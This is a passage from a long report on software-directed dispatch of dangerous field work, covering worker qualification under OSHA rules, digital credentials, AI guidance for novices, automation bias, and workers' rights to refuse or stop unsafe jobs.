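Outsiders can't tell which of Amazon's two teams is right without their data. The Soteria policies also date from the pandemic, when much else in the warehouses changed. A few days after the Senate report, Amazon settled a federal case about ergonomic hazards by agreeing to company-wide measures and a $145,000 penalty. The settlement dealt with strain from lifting and posture and does not establish that software-set targets caused the injuries. Pace and injury are still likely to be linked in repetitive warehouse work, where each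 extra lift adds strain. None of this evidence shows how many jobs are safe for a technician who does four different repairs in a day.

Limiting hours alone may only lead workers to make up the time in other unsafe ways. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, studied an American rule that made lorry drivers record their hours electronically. Drivers broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents did not fall, and drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding. They had the same distance to cover but less freedom to work longer hours.

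The water company should therefore limit the amount of work in a shift as well as the shift's length, and set a minimum time for each type of job. It could base those times on repairs in which technicians completed every lockout step, and have the gate hold any order with a shorter deadline. In the pump repair, the gate would have run that check at 11:45, when the agent added a new seal to the job, and held the change until somebody moved the deadline from 14:00 to 14:25.

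## Whether a credential shows that a worker can do the job safely

The sample record of the pump order described the responder as "Technician 212, authorised to isolate pumps". A longer deadline would have given her time for a full lockout, but she would also have needed to know how to isolate that particular pump. A credential is evidence of that knowledge, and its strength depends on who issued it, what they tested and how long ago.

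### Competent, qualified and authorised

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses three terms that sound alike but mean different things. Its construction rules, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller in *1926.32 Definitions* (2025), define the first two. The third comes from its lockout standard, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
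|---|---|---|
| Competent person | Can recognise present and foreseeable hazards, and has the authority to correct them promptly | Orders everyone out of a trench when a wall starts to crack |
| Qualified person | Has shown an ability to solve problems in the work, and has either a recognised degree, certificate or professional standing, or extensive knowledge, training and experience | Designs the supports for the trench |
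| Authorised employee | Locks or tags out a machine in order to service it | Fits her padlock to the pump's power switch |

The trench examples follow the National Insulation Association's *What Is a "Competent Person?"*, which adds that one person can fill both roles if they meet both definitions. OSHA (1992) explained in a letter of interpretation that a qualified engineer may have more technical expertise than a competent person but lack the skill to recognise hazards or the authority to correct them.

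Competence includes authority, which no examining body can grant. If a company moves the power to change a job from the foreman to dispatch software, it may no longer have a competent person on site, even though the foreman knows as much as before. The opposite mistake is to give someone the title without the knowledge. Phil Colleran, a former OSHA compliance officer, told Safety+Health (2025) that "competence is demonstrated, not certified".

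Some dangerous jobs do not require a certificate. According to an OSHA letter reproduced by J. J. Keller, only people whom the employer had approved or assigned could operate an aerial lift, a platform that raises workers to a height, but no OSHA rule specifically required them to hold a certificate. A dispatch system that searched only for certificates would not have checked whether the employer had approved or assigned the worker, which the rule did require.

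### What the electric power rule requires

OSHA's *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution*, numbered 29 CFR 1910.269, is a good test of how much a certificate proves, because mistakes in this work can kill. A qualified employee must know how the equipment involved is built, how it operates and what its hazards are. She must also have training and competence in five things:

- telling live parts from other parts
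- working out the voltage of exposed live parts
- knowing how close she may come to them, and keeping that distance
- using protective equipment and insulated tools properly
- recognising electrical hazards and controlling or avoiding them.

The employer must make sure that each employee has demonstrated proficiency before it treats the training as complete, so attending a course is not enough. Until July 2014, the rule also required employers to certify this training. The current version describes records as one way to track who has demonstrated proficiency but does not require them, so a technician can be qualified without any document that software could find.

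OSHA made a similar change to its general electrical rules in 2007. Occupational Health & Safety (2009) reports that the old definition of a qualified person required only familiarity with the equipment and its hazards, while the new one requires training and demonstrated skills. OSHA also requires crane repair staff to be qualified for the specific equipment and task.

A worker's qualification can also lapse in ways that a five-year certificate would not show. Under the electric power rule, an employee needs more training if an inspection shows that she is not following safe practices, if new equipment or procedures require different practices, or if a job calls for practices she does not normally use. OSHA considers retraining necessary before any task she performs less than once a year.

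Under the rule, an employer can also accept someone who trained elsewhere by confirming the earlier training, examining or interviewing her before she does any of the work, and then supervising her closely until she has demonstrated proficiency. A certificate from her last job helps only with confirming the training.

### Identity, licence, authorisation and fitness

A dispatch system has to check four separate things, and most of the ways it can fail come from treating one as proof of another.

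| Check | Question | Useful evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person in the records? | A document check at hiring and a secure login | A colleague using her phone |
| Licence | Has a recognised body tested her in this kind of work? | A certificate | Whether she knows this equipment |
| Employer's authorisation | Has her employer assessed and approved her for this task on this equipment? | An entry naming the task and the model | Whether she has done it lately |
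| Present fitness | Can she do it safely here and today? | Hours worked, recent practice and her own answer | Conditions that change after the check |

Whether a worker can do a job safely depends on the site as well as the worker. The electric power rule requires someone to determine the relevant conditions before work starts, including voltages, the condition of poles and the weather. The employer must give the person in charge all the information it has about these conditions. The person in charge then briefs the crew on the hazards, procedures, special precautions, energy sources and protective equipment, and briefs them again if a significant change could affect their safety. A technician who works alone needs no briefing, but the employer must plan the job as though one were required. An order that gives only a location and a deadline falls well short of these requirements.

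An errand marketplace usually has nobody to do the third check, and the client may not realise that an errand needs it. Even an easy errand, such as photographing a meter, may take the worker inside a substation. According to ISHN's *OSHA required training for non electrically qualified workers*, employees who aren't electrical workers but whose work exposes them to electrical hazards must at least know what is safe to touch in the areas they enter. The rule covers employees, so a freelancer may lack even that protection unless the marketplace or the client provides it.

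### Digital credentials

A photograph of a certificate is easy to forge and does not show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it. A verifiable credential is a digital file that its issuer signs, so that software can detect forgery or alteration. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 2.0 of its format for such files as a standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. The issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps it, and the verifier checks it. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* notes that a machine can fill any of these three roles, so a dispatch system can be the verifier.

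At an electricity company, the check could work like this:

1. The software asks the technician for two facts, that she holds a high-voltage certificate and that her employer has authorised her on a certain model of circuit breaker.
2. She approves the request on her phone, which sends the signed credentials.
3. The software checks the signatures.
4. It checks that the company accepts each issuer for that kind of claim.
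5. It compares the expiry time with the end of the job. A certificate that expires at midnight is valid when a night repair starts at 22:00 but not when it finishes at 02:00.
6. It looks up whether the issuer has suspended or revoked either credential.
7. It checks that the person who presents the credentials is the person they describe.
8. It applies the company's own rules, such as one requiring practice within the past year.

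The fourth step is easy to overlook, but it matters because a training firm that passes everyone can sign its certificates as securely as a strict one. Under a draft of the standard, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a verifier that has confirmed a credential is genuine and current must still evaluate the issuer and the claims under its own policies. Someone at the company therefore has to decide which issuers to trust and keep the list up to date.

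The holder can also show only part of a credential, as van der Hiel explains in a W3C announcement. The technician could prove that she has a high-voltage certificate without revealing her date of birth, home address or exam marks. This would help with the excessive demands for proof on errand marketplaces, because a client could confirm a freelancer's licence while the marketplace kept her legal name private. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), two of the related documents had not yet become standards in May 2025. One of them covers BBS, a signature method that supports this kind of partial disclosure.

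Digital credentials work best for licences and authorisations. A doctor could sign a statement that a technician is fit to work at height until March, without naming any medical condition. But no issuer can certify in advance that she will have slept properly before a particular callout, so the software has to prompt her to report whether she has, and she must be able to answer honestly without losing pay.

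### A match that should fail

Suppose that at 12:00 the electricity company's system must send someone to a remote substation to replace a circuit breaker's operating mechanism by 17:00. The work takes two hours. Three technicians are on shift, and all have valid high-voltage certificates.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 20 minutes | 55 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Authorised on this model | No | Yes | Yes |
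| Last performed this task | Never | 15 months ago | 3 months ago |
| Result | Not authorised | Needs retraining first | Can go, if she is fit today |

A system that looks for the nearest certified technician would send Asha. Her identity and certificate are not in doubt, and she may be excellent at repairing other breakers, but this model may store energy in a spring that she has never had to release. Carla would arrive at 13:30 and finish at 15:30, an hour and a half before the deadline, so the company would gain nothing from the 70 minutes Asha would save on the road.

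The software should first remove everyone who fails any of the four checks, then compare distances. If it instead added up points, with up to 60 for being close, 20 for a certificate and 20 for authorisation, Asha might score 60 + 20 = 80 and Carla 15 + 20 + 20 = 55. Asha's short drive would then make up for her missing authorisation, much as a large expected saving could outweigh the technician's safety in Whatcott's spending rule.

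A supervisor in a hurry could add Asha's name to the list of authorised staff, but that wouldn't make her more skilled. He could confirm her earlier training and interview her by telephone, but the rule would still require her to be closely supervised until she had shown she could do the work. If the breaker were likely to fail within the hour, neither Ben nor Carla could finish in time. The software should then report that nobody suitable is available, so that the control room can reroute the power and keep people away.

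Asha could still go with Carla and learn. Under the electric power rule's definitions, as reprinted by J. J. Keller, a trainee generally counts as qualified for duties she has shown she can perform safely at her level, as long as a qualified person supervises her directly. The software would have to record that this permission depends on Carla's presence, and Asha would have to stop if Carla left for another job.

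The company must also check the crew as a whole. When two or more people do field work on exposed equipment at 50 volts or more, the rule generally requires at least two of them to have first-aid training. Two technicians could therefore each pass the individual checks but not qualify as a crew, because only one is trained in resuscitation.

In the European Union, software that passes Ben over because of his recent work history may come under the AI Act's stricter duties. Complying with those duties is better than avoiding them by sending him without checking that he can do the job safely.

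### What a supervisor of the system should know

The AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but does not require them to pass an exam. OSHA's definition of a competent person is a good starting point for a dispatch supervisor, because it requires both the ability to recognise a hazard and the authority to act on it. A supervisor who can cancel any order but has never seen a circuit breaker opened has the authority but not the ability to recognise the hazard.

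The rules for electricity grids require more. Under the electric power rule, a system operator, who runs the system or part of it, must be a qualified person. NERC, which sets the North American grid standards, also requires operators in certain real-time positions to earn a certificate by passing an exam. The certificate covers general knowledge that an operator can take to another company. A separate NERC standard requires employers to verify that their operators can perform the real-time tasks specific to the company's own network.

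Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The 2022 ordinance that set out the details called for the supervisor to have an engineering or similar technical qualification, as well as training on the vehicle.

The grid model suits dispatch better, because a supervisor needs to know how repairs are done to notice when a deadline is too short, as in the pump order. An engineering degree would not necessarily teach her that. She does need some of the knowledge Germany requires, such as what the sensors cannot distinguish, but the company could teach her that on its own system. The drill with deliberately faulty orders could serve as her practical exam.

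Anyone who audits the work needs practical knowledge too. The lockout standard requires an authorised employee to inspect each procedure at least once a year, and that employee can't be someone who is using the procedure. A supervisor can't replace that inspection by looking at uploaded photographs of padlocks, because the lock in a photograph may be on the wrong valve.

### Whether AI guidance can replace qualification

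The company might send Asha anyway and have an AI system talk her through the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, and far less training than Asha. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

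The participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The people who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
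| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first result does not rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm, but the estimated probability of a benefit was about 85%.

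AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for that task. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group but requested the right ones about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

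The most worrying finding for dangerous work is that the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though its members were no more likely to finish the core sequence. That is progress in a laboratory with unlimited attempts, but at a substation it could mean that AI guidance gets a novice past the cabinet door and leaves her in front of live equipment she doesn't understand. The trial measured success, not injuries, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

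The evidence has other limits. The models are now more than a year old, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and growing cells is very different from repairing a breaker. Asha also differs from the participants because she already knows enough to question some bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, while novices may not notice an error. HardwareDx shortened repairs in Google's data centres, which fits that explanation because the technicians it directed already did this work.

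AI guidance therefore looks more useful as an aid for qualified people, or as part of their training, than as a substitute for qualification. The electric power rule allows classroom and on-the-job training but requires the employee to demonstrate proficiency. If Asha learns with an AI system, she should show that she can carry out the steps that protect her life when the system isn't helping her, because her phone may lose its signal inside the substation or the model may misidentify a terminal in a photograph.

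### Losing skill while keeping the certificate

A qualified technician can also lose skill if software makes most of the diagnoses. Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they rarely use applies here, as does OSHA's criterion for retraining. Suppose 20 technicians used to diagnose 200 faults a year, or ten each, and software now diagnoses all but the eight hardest. If those eight go to technicians at random, each technician has a (19/20)⁸, or about 66%, chance of getting none in a year. About 13 of the 20 would therefore diagnose no faults alone that year, but their certificates would still be valid.

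OSHA's benchmark covers safe work practices, not diagnosis, and a year without practice does not prove that a technician has lost a skill. Hong and colleagues' trial can't measure skill loss either, because its participants were beginners. The company would have to test its own staff, for example by having technicians diagnose past faults without the software and comparing their results from year to year.

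The company could also reserve some ordinary faults for technicians to diagnose without the software. Two a year for each technician would take 40 of the 200 faults, 32 more than the software leaves to them now. Those repairs might take longer, so the company should choose faults where a delay is harmless. It should also record this practice as part of each technician's authorisation, since the technician at Whatcott's transformer could reject the software's diagnosis only because she could still make her own.

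## Whether workers will refuse a wrong order, and whether they are free to

A technician who can still diagnose a fault may recognise a wrong order, but she also has to act on what she knows. She can refuse to do the job herself or stop it for everybody, and the law treats these separately. A right to refuse protects a worker who keeps herself out of danger. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job she believes is dangerous, without asking permission first, and some industries require workers to use it.

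### The right to refuse

The leading American case began at a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried appliance parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers cleared the screen and sometimes had to step on it. Several fell partly through, and one fell to the floor but survived. On 28 June 1974 another man fell through and died. The company made some repairs and forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame.

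According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, then complained to the maintenance superintendent and later to the safety director. When they asked the director for the local OSHA office's contact details, he told them they "had better stop and think", but gave them the details. The next night their foreman ordered them to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's own ban. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

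The Court unanimously upheld a federal rule that protects a refusal of this kind. An employee has to meet all of its conditions:

- She refuses in good faith.
- A reasonable person in her position would see a real danger of death or serious injury.
- She has no reasonable alternative, which OSHA describes as a safe alternative assignment.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through official channels, such as an inspection.
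- Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, and it has not done so.

This protection is narrow. The rule does not require the employer to pay for work that an employee refuses, and the Court left open whether Deemer and Cornwell should get their six hours' pay. The rule also gives the employee no power to make the employer fix the hazard or move her colleagues away from it. If a court later decides that she acted unreasonably, the employer may dismiss her. Some union contracts give a right to refuse, but OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* warns that the agency cannot enforce them.

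A technician who refused the pump order would easily meet the condition about time, because no inspector could arrive before a 14:00 deadline. The last condition is harder to apply when software gives the order. If she asks the dispatch agent about the upstream valve and it replies "closed", she has arguably asked her employer, since the company chose that channel. But the reply could make her refusal look less reasonable, because a court would consider what she had been told. She would be safer if she could ring a person and describe what she saw.

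The International Labour Organization's Convention 155, adopted in 1981, protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health. They must report the danger to their supervisor at once, and the employer can't require anyone to return while it continues. National law decides which consequences are undue. The United States has not ratified the convention. Article 5 of the newer Convention 193 would give platform workers similar protection.

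### The power to stop a job for everyone

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) then required companies working in American waters to establish two related powers, stop-work authority and ultimate work authority.

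The current federal regulation, as published online in the eCFR, gives everyone on the facility the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate work authority decides that the imminent danger does not exist or has passed. That person must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

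The company must make sure everybody knows who holds the ultimate authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several rigs work together, one person holds it for the whole operation. Hurwitz, writing in the trade magazine Offshore, stresses that these features are mandatory and that the rule obliges workers to stop dangerous work. The arrangement makes stopping easier than restarting. A welder who smells gas can halt the job on a suspicion, and the person who wants to resume it must show that it is safe.

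American railways use a different method, the good-faith challenge. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026) reprints the rule, which requires employers to guarantee track workers an "absolute right" to challenge whether the protection against trains complies with the railway's rules. The worker may stay clear of the track until the employer resolves the challenge. She must be able to explain her concern, but she does not have to show that death or serious injury is likely. She only needs to compare the protection in place with a manual that her employer must keep readily available.

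The challenge covers only protection against trains and other machines on the track. According to the guidance, the person in charge may let the rest of the crew keep working while the employer resolves the dispute, but may be breaking the rules if the worker turns out to be right. *Good faith safety challenge* (2024), a newer rule for urban rail systems in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a worker refuse any assignment she believes is unsafe and requires the whole group to stay clear until the matter is resolved. This seems the better rule when the missing protection is a lookout, since everyone on the track depends on the lookout.

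An aircraft's captain has the broadest power. American flight rules make the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft, and allow a pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Nobody has to approve the decision first, because nobody else could make it in time, but the regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. Even this power has had to accommodate machines since the fatal collision at Überlingen, which happened after a crew followed the controller instead of the collision-avoidance system.

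| Rule | Who may refuse or stop | Who decides what happens next | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal rule | An employee, for herself | The employer, then a court if they disagree | The employer may not discriminate, but need not pay for refused work |
| Convention 155 | A worker, for herself | The employer, who can't order a return while the danger continues | No "undue consequences", as national practice defines them |
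| US offshore rule | Anyone, for the whole job | The person with ultimate work authority | The company's procedures must exclude reprisals |
| US railway rule | A track worker, for herself | The employer, under a written procedure | The employer must guarantee the right to challenge |
| US flight rules | The pilot in command, for the aircraft | The pilot | None in the rule itself; a separate law protects airline staff who report safety violations |

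Unlike a right to refuse, a duty to stop protects colleagues as well as the worker who speaks up. But it also lets the company blame a worker who does not stop. After the pump accident, the company could argue that the technician broke the rules by carrying on. The railway guidance avoids part of this problem because it requires the employer to guarantee a right to challenge, and a worker who does not use that right does not break the provision. A company that wants a duty to stop should apply it only where the worker could see the danger and had time to act.

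### Whether people refuse

People who have the power to refuse may not use it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in a staged fire. A machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. On the way, it led some of them into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

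In a Georgia Tech experiment on emergency evacuation, a robot pointed volunteers to an exit at the back of the building, although they could have left by the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had seen it fail minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the robot appeared to break down or made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Only the obvious mistakes made people question it, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

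The main result is striking, but only 13 of the 26 volunteers had seen the robot fail. None of those 13 refused to follow it, but with so few people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about one in five. Most of the volunteers were college students, who may have assumed that the university would keep them safe. They also had no evidence that the back exit was unsafe. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the share of people who follow such a robot as a measure of its usefulness as well as of trust. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the volunteers there could see the problem.

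In the team's earlier simulations, without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may lead people to shift responsibility to the machine. If so, technicians would be least likely to question an urgent order, which is when a mistake may do the most damage. But the experiments differed, so something other than the danger may explain the different results.

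Professionals can also defer to a machine that is wrong, even when they can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were free to reject the suggestions without penalty. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

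Experiments on AI and robot managers have tested obedience more directly. In a 2025 study by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo, volunteers did the tedious job of changing file extensions. If they paused for more than ten seconds, a supervisor, either a humanoid robot or a person, urged them to continue. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the person. Those under the robot also changed fewer files, 224 on average compared with 355.

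Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, found that participants followed a pointless rule about as often when ChatGPT had set it (64.3%) as when a person had (63.9%), even though following it left them worse off and breaking it harmed nobody. Participants who felt closer to whoever set the rule, human or AI, were more influenced by what they thought others would do or expect.

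People seem more willing to resist a plainly wrong instruction when it comes from software than when it comes from a human supervisor. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* reports four experiments, with 1,701 people in total, whose results all point this way. One explanation is that people see less of a mind in an AI supervisor. But some people will still harm others on a machine's orders. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them* describes a version of Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake.

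Workers might also be less likely to notice bad treatment from an AI manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), AI managers scored workers more harshly than human managers did and paid them 40% less. Workers felt less fairly treated when their scores fell short of their own assessment, but this effect was weaker under AI managers, and the AI-managed workers stayed motivated. Workers might likewise tolerate an unreasonable pace from an AI manager, although the experiment did not test this.

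In these studies of human and machine managers, people obeyed the machine about as readily as the human, or somewhat less. Even so, more than 60% complied with the machine in each of the two studies that reported rates of obedience, although the task in one was tedious and the rule in the other had no purpose. None of the experiments exposed workers to physical danger in a job they needed, so these rates can't predict what a technician would do at a pump. But such high compliance is a good reason not to make her refusal the only protection.

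### Why workers keep going

Evidence of how workers use stop-work authority is scarce. The American offshore rule requires companies to record training and decisions to resume work, but not to count stops or look for jobs that somebody should have stopped. Even if companies did count stops, a low number could mean either that the work was safe or that workers were afraid to stop it.

Fear of punishment is a plausible reason for silence. The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon cited a survey of crews at Transocean, the rig's owner, from shortly before the disaster. Of those who responded, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey measured what people believed about their colleagues, not how many kept quiet. Workers who refuse can risk punishment even when they have strong reasons. Whirlpool reprimanded Deemer and Cornwell for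 refusing less than two weeks after a colleague's death, even though the company had apparently banned the work.

Platform workers can lose a few hours' pay, get lower ratings that push some of them into unsafe jobs, or lose their accounts altogether. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or up to one in six of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts, and the survey may have attracted people with grievances, but drivers who have heard of such cases can fear deactivation without knowing the exact rate.

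Unpaid waiting makes a refusal more expensive. Workers told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders. Suppose a courier earns $12 for a half-hour order and normally waits half an hour for the next one. If she refuses an order, she may earn nothing for an hour. The platform can offer the order to someone else within seconds.

The penalty can also be hard to see. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A platform could punish safety refusals in the same way without dismissing anyone. A courier would notice only that she had fewer shifts, and she could not easily prove why.

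Freelancers on errand marketplaces have even less security. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a client on RentAHuman can engage a worker and then close the task without assigning it to her, leaving her without payment or recourse. Someone who has travelled to a warehouse therefore has a strong reason to finish the job before the client closes the task, even if the roof looks unsafe.

### When a stop is worth its cost

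Suppose stopping a repair costs $5,000 in lost time and a second visit, and an injury would cost $10 million. If p is the probability of injury, stopping pays when:

p × $10,000,000 > $5,000

This gives a threshold of 1 in 2,000. At a risk of 1 in 500, the expected cost of continuing is $20,000, four times the cost of the stop. Nobody at a pump can sense a risk of 1 in 2,000, so the company has to translate the threshold into signs a technician can recognise, such as a valve in a different position from the one in the order, or pressure that remains after she has drained the pipe.

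Most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If technicians stop 500 jobs that each carry a 1 in 500 chance of injury, they will prevent one injury on average, and the other 499 jobs would have gone well. The stops cost $2.5 million and save $10 million, but a manager who judges each stop by whether it prevented an accident would criticise nearly all of them.

The threshold also depends on who pays. The earlier example of an anonymous client on a marketplace assumed that an injured freelancer recovered her losses in one case out of eight. That client expects to pay $1.25 million of the $10 million, so stopping saves the client money only if the danger is above 1 in 250. If the danger is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 250, the freelancer should stop, but the client profits if she carries on.

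Workers may also have little incentive to stop, especially when the danger is to somebody else. If stopping costs a technician $300 in pay and the person at risk is a colleague downstream, she loses money to protect him. The American refusal rule offers little help because it protects employees who avoid danger to themselves. This is a good argument for the kind of stop-work authority used offshore, combined with pay for the time lost.

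Employers have reasonable objections to giving everyone this power. Some workers will mistake a harmless noise for a danger, and a few may stop jobs to win an argument with a manager. In the Whirlpool case, the company argued that Congress had wanted to stop employees from walking off the job to intimidate or harass their employers. The railway rule leaves less room for abuse because it requires an honest concern that the worker can explain. A challenge made without such a concern breaks the rule.

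Mistaken stops also cost money. If a company's technicians do 5,000 jobs a year and needlessly stop 2% of them, the 100 stops, at $5,000 each, cost $500,000 a year. The company would break even if accepting these stops prevented one $10 million injury every 20 years, but it can't know in advance whether it will. The better way to reduce the cost is to answer technicians' concerns quickly, so that they lose ten minutes instead of a day. If a call costs $50 and reliably reveals the danger, it is worth making whenever the risk of a $10 million injury is above 1 in 200,000.

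Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose the pump supplies a hospital, and stopping the repair creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally serious harm to a patient. The stop then has an expected cost of $15,000, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 667. The technician may not know about the hospital, just as the supervisor may not know about the valve. She should still be able to stop at once if she is in danger, but the company has to find another way to supply the hospital rather than press her to continue. Her diagnosis may also be wrong, as it could have been at the transformer beside the construction crew.

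### What a usable override needs

A technician needs enough time to use an override. When she pauses the pump job, the app should suspend the deadline and stop sending reminders. In the experiment with computer files, the supervisor urged people on after a ten-second pause. A dispatch app that prompts a technician whenever she falls behind would put her under the same kind of pressure while she decided whether the job was safe.

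She also needs information that could prove the order wrong. Adding "last confirmed nine days ago" to "upstream valve closed" gives her a reason to check. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot used in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. No dispatch system works perfectly, so each one should show the age of its data and any disagreement between sensors. The radiologists' results suggest that this will help but not solve the problem, because many of them accepted wrong suggestions even though they could see the scans.

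A person has to answer when the worker calls. The railway rule requires the briefing before a job to cover how workers can reach the person in charge, and what to do if they can't. The water company's order could give the duty engineer's name and number, and a second number to call if nobody answers within five minutes. If nobody answers that one either, the job stays stopped. The dispatch agent may collect her photographs and pass them on, but it should not decide whether her objection is valid, since it would be reviewing its own order.

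A worker must not lose money or future work for refusing an order. The company should pay her normal wage for the lost time and leave safety stops out of her ratings and speed targets. A platform should pay for at least the journey and the time spent at the site. It should also compare the number and value of jobs it offers workers before and after they refuse, because allocation software might learn to offer less work to people who object, even if nobody programmed it to. A worker can still be disciplined for a claim she knew was false, but a person should investigate first.

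When a worker refuses an order, the stop has to apply to the job as well as to the worker. Otherwise, dispatch software may offer the refused order to the next technician, who wouldn't know about the open valve. While an inspector's decision is pending, Ontario's safety law requires employers to tell a replacement worker about the earlier refusal and the reasons for it. For dangerous work, the company should go further and freeze the job, as the rule for urban rail systems requires, until somebody has resolved the objection.

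Only a named person should be able to restart it, and that person should record what has changed. For pump 4, the entry might be "valve closed and locked at 12:40, pressure checked at zero". An entry that said only "technician reassured" would not be enough. The offshore rule is a good model, but the person who decides may also be under pressure to restore production. For example, a bonus for keeping the pumps running would give the duty engineer a reason to restart too soon.

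The company should review stops by asking what the technician could reasonably have known at the time. It also has to look for the jobs that nobody stopped, because these leave no refusal in the records. Auditors could visit a random sample of sites during the work and ask technicians in confidence when they last carried on despite a doubt. In a training yard, with no pressure in the pipe, an instructor could give technicians an order that lists an open valve as closed and see who stops. If 12 of 20 continue, the company has learned something it could not have learned from a year without accidents, and it can ask all 12 why they continued.
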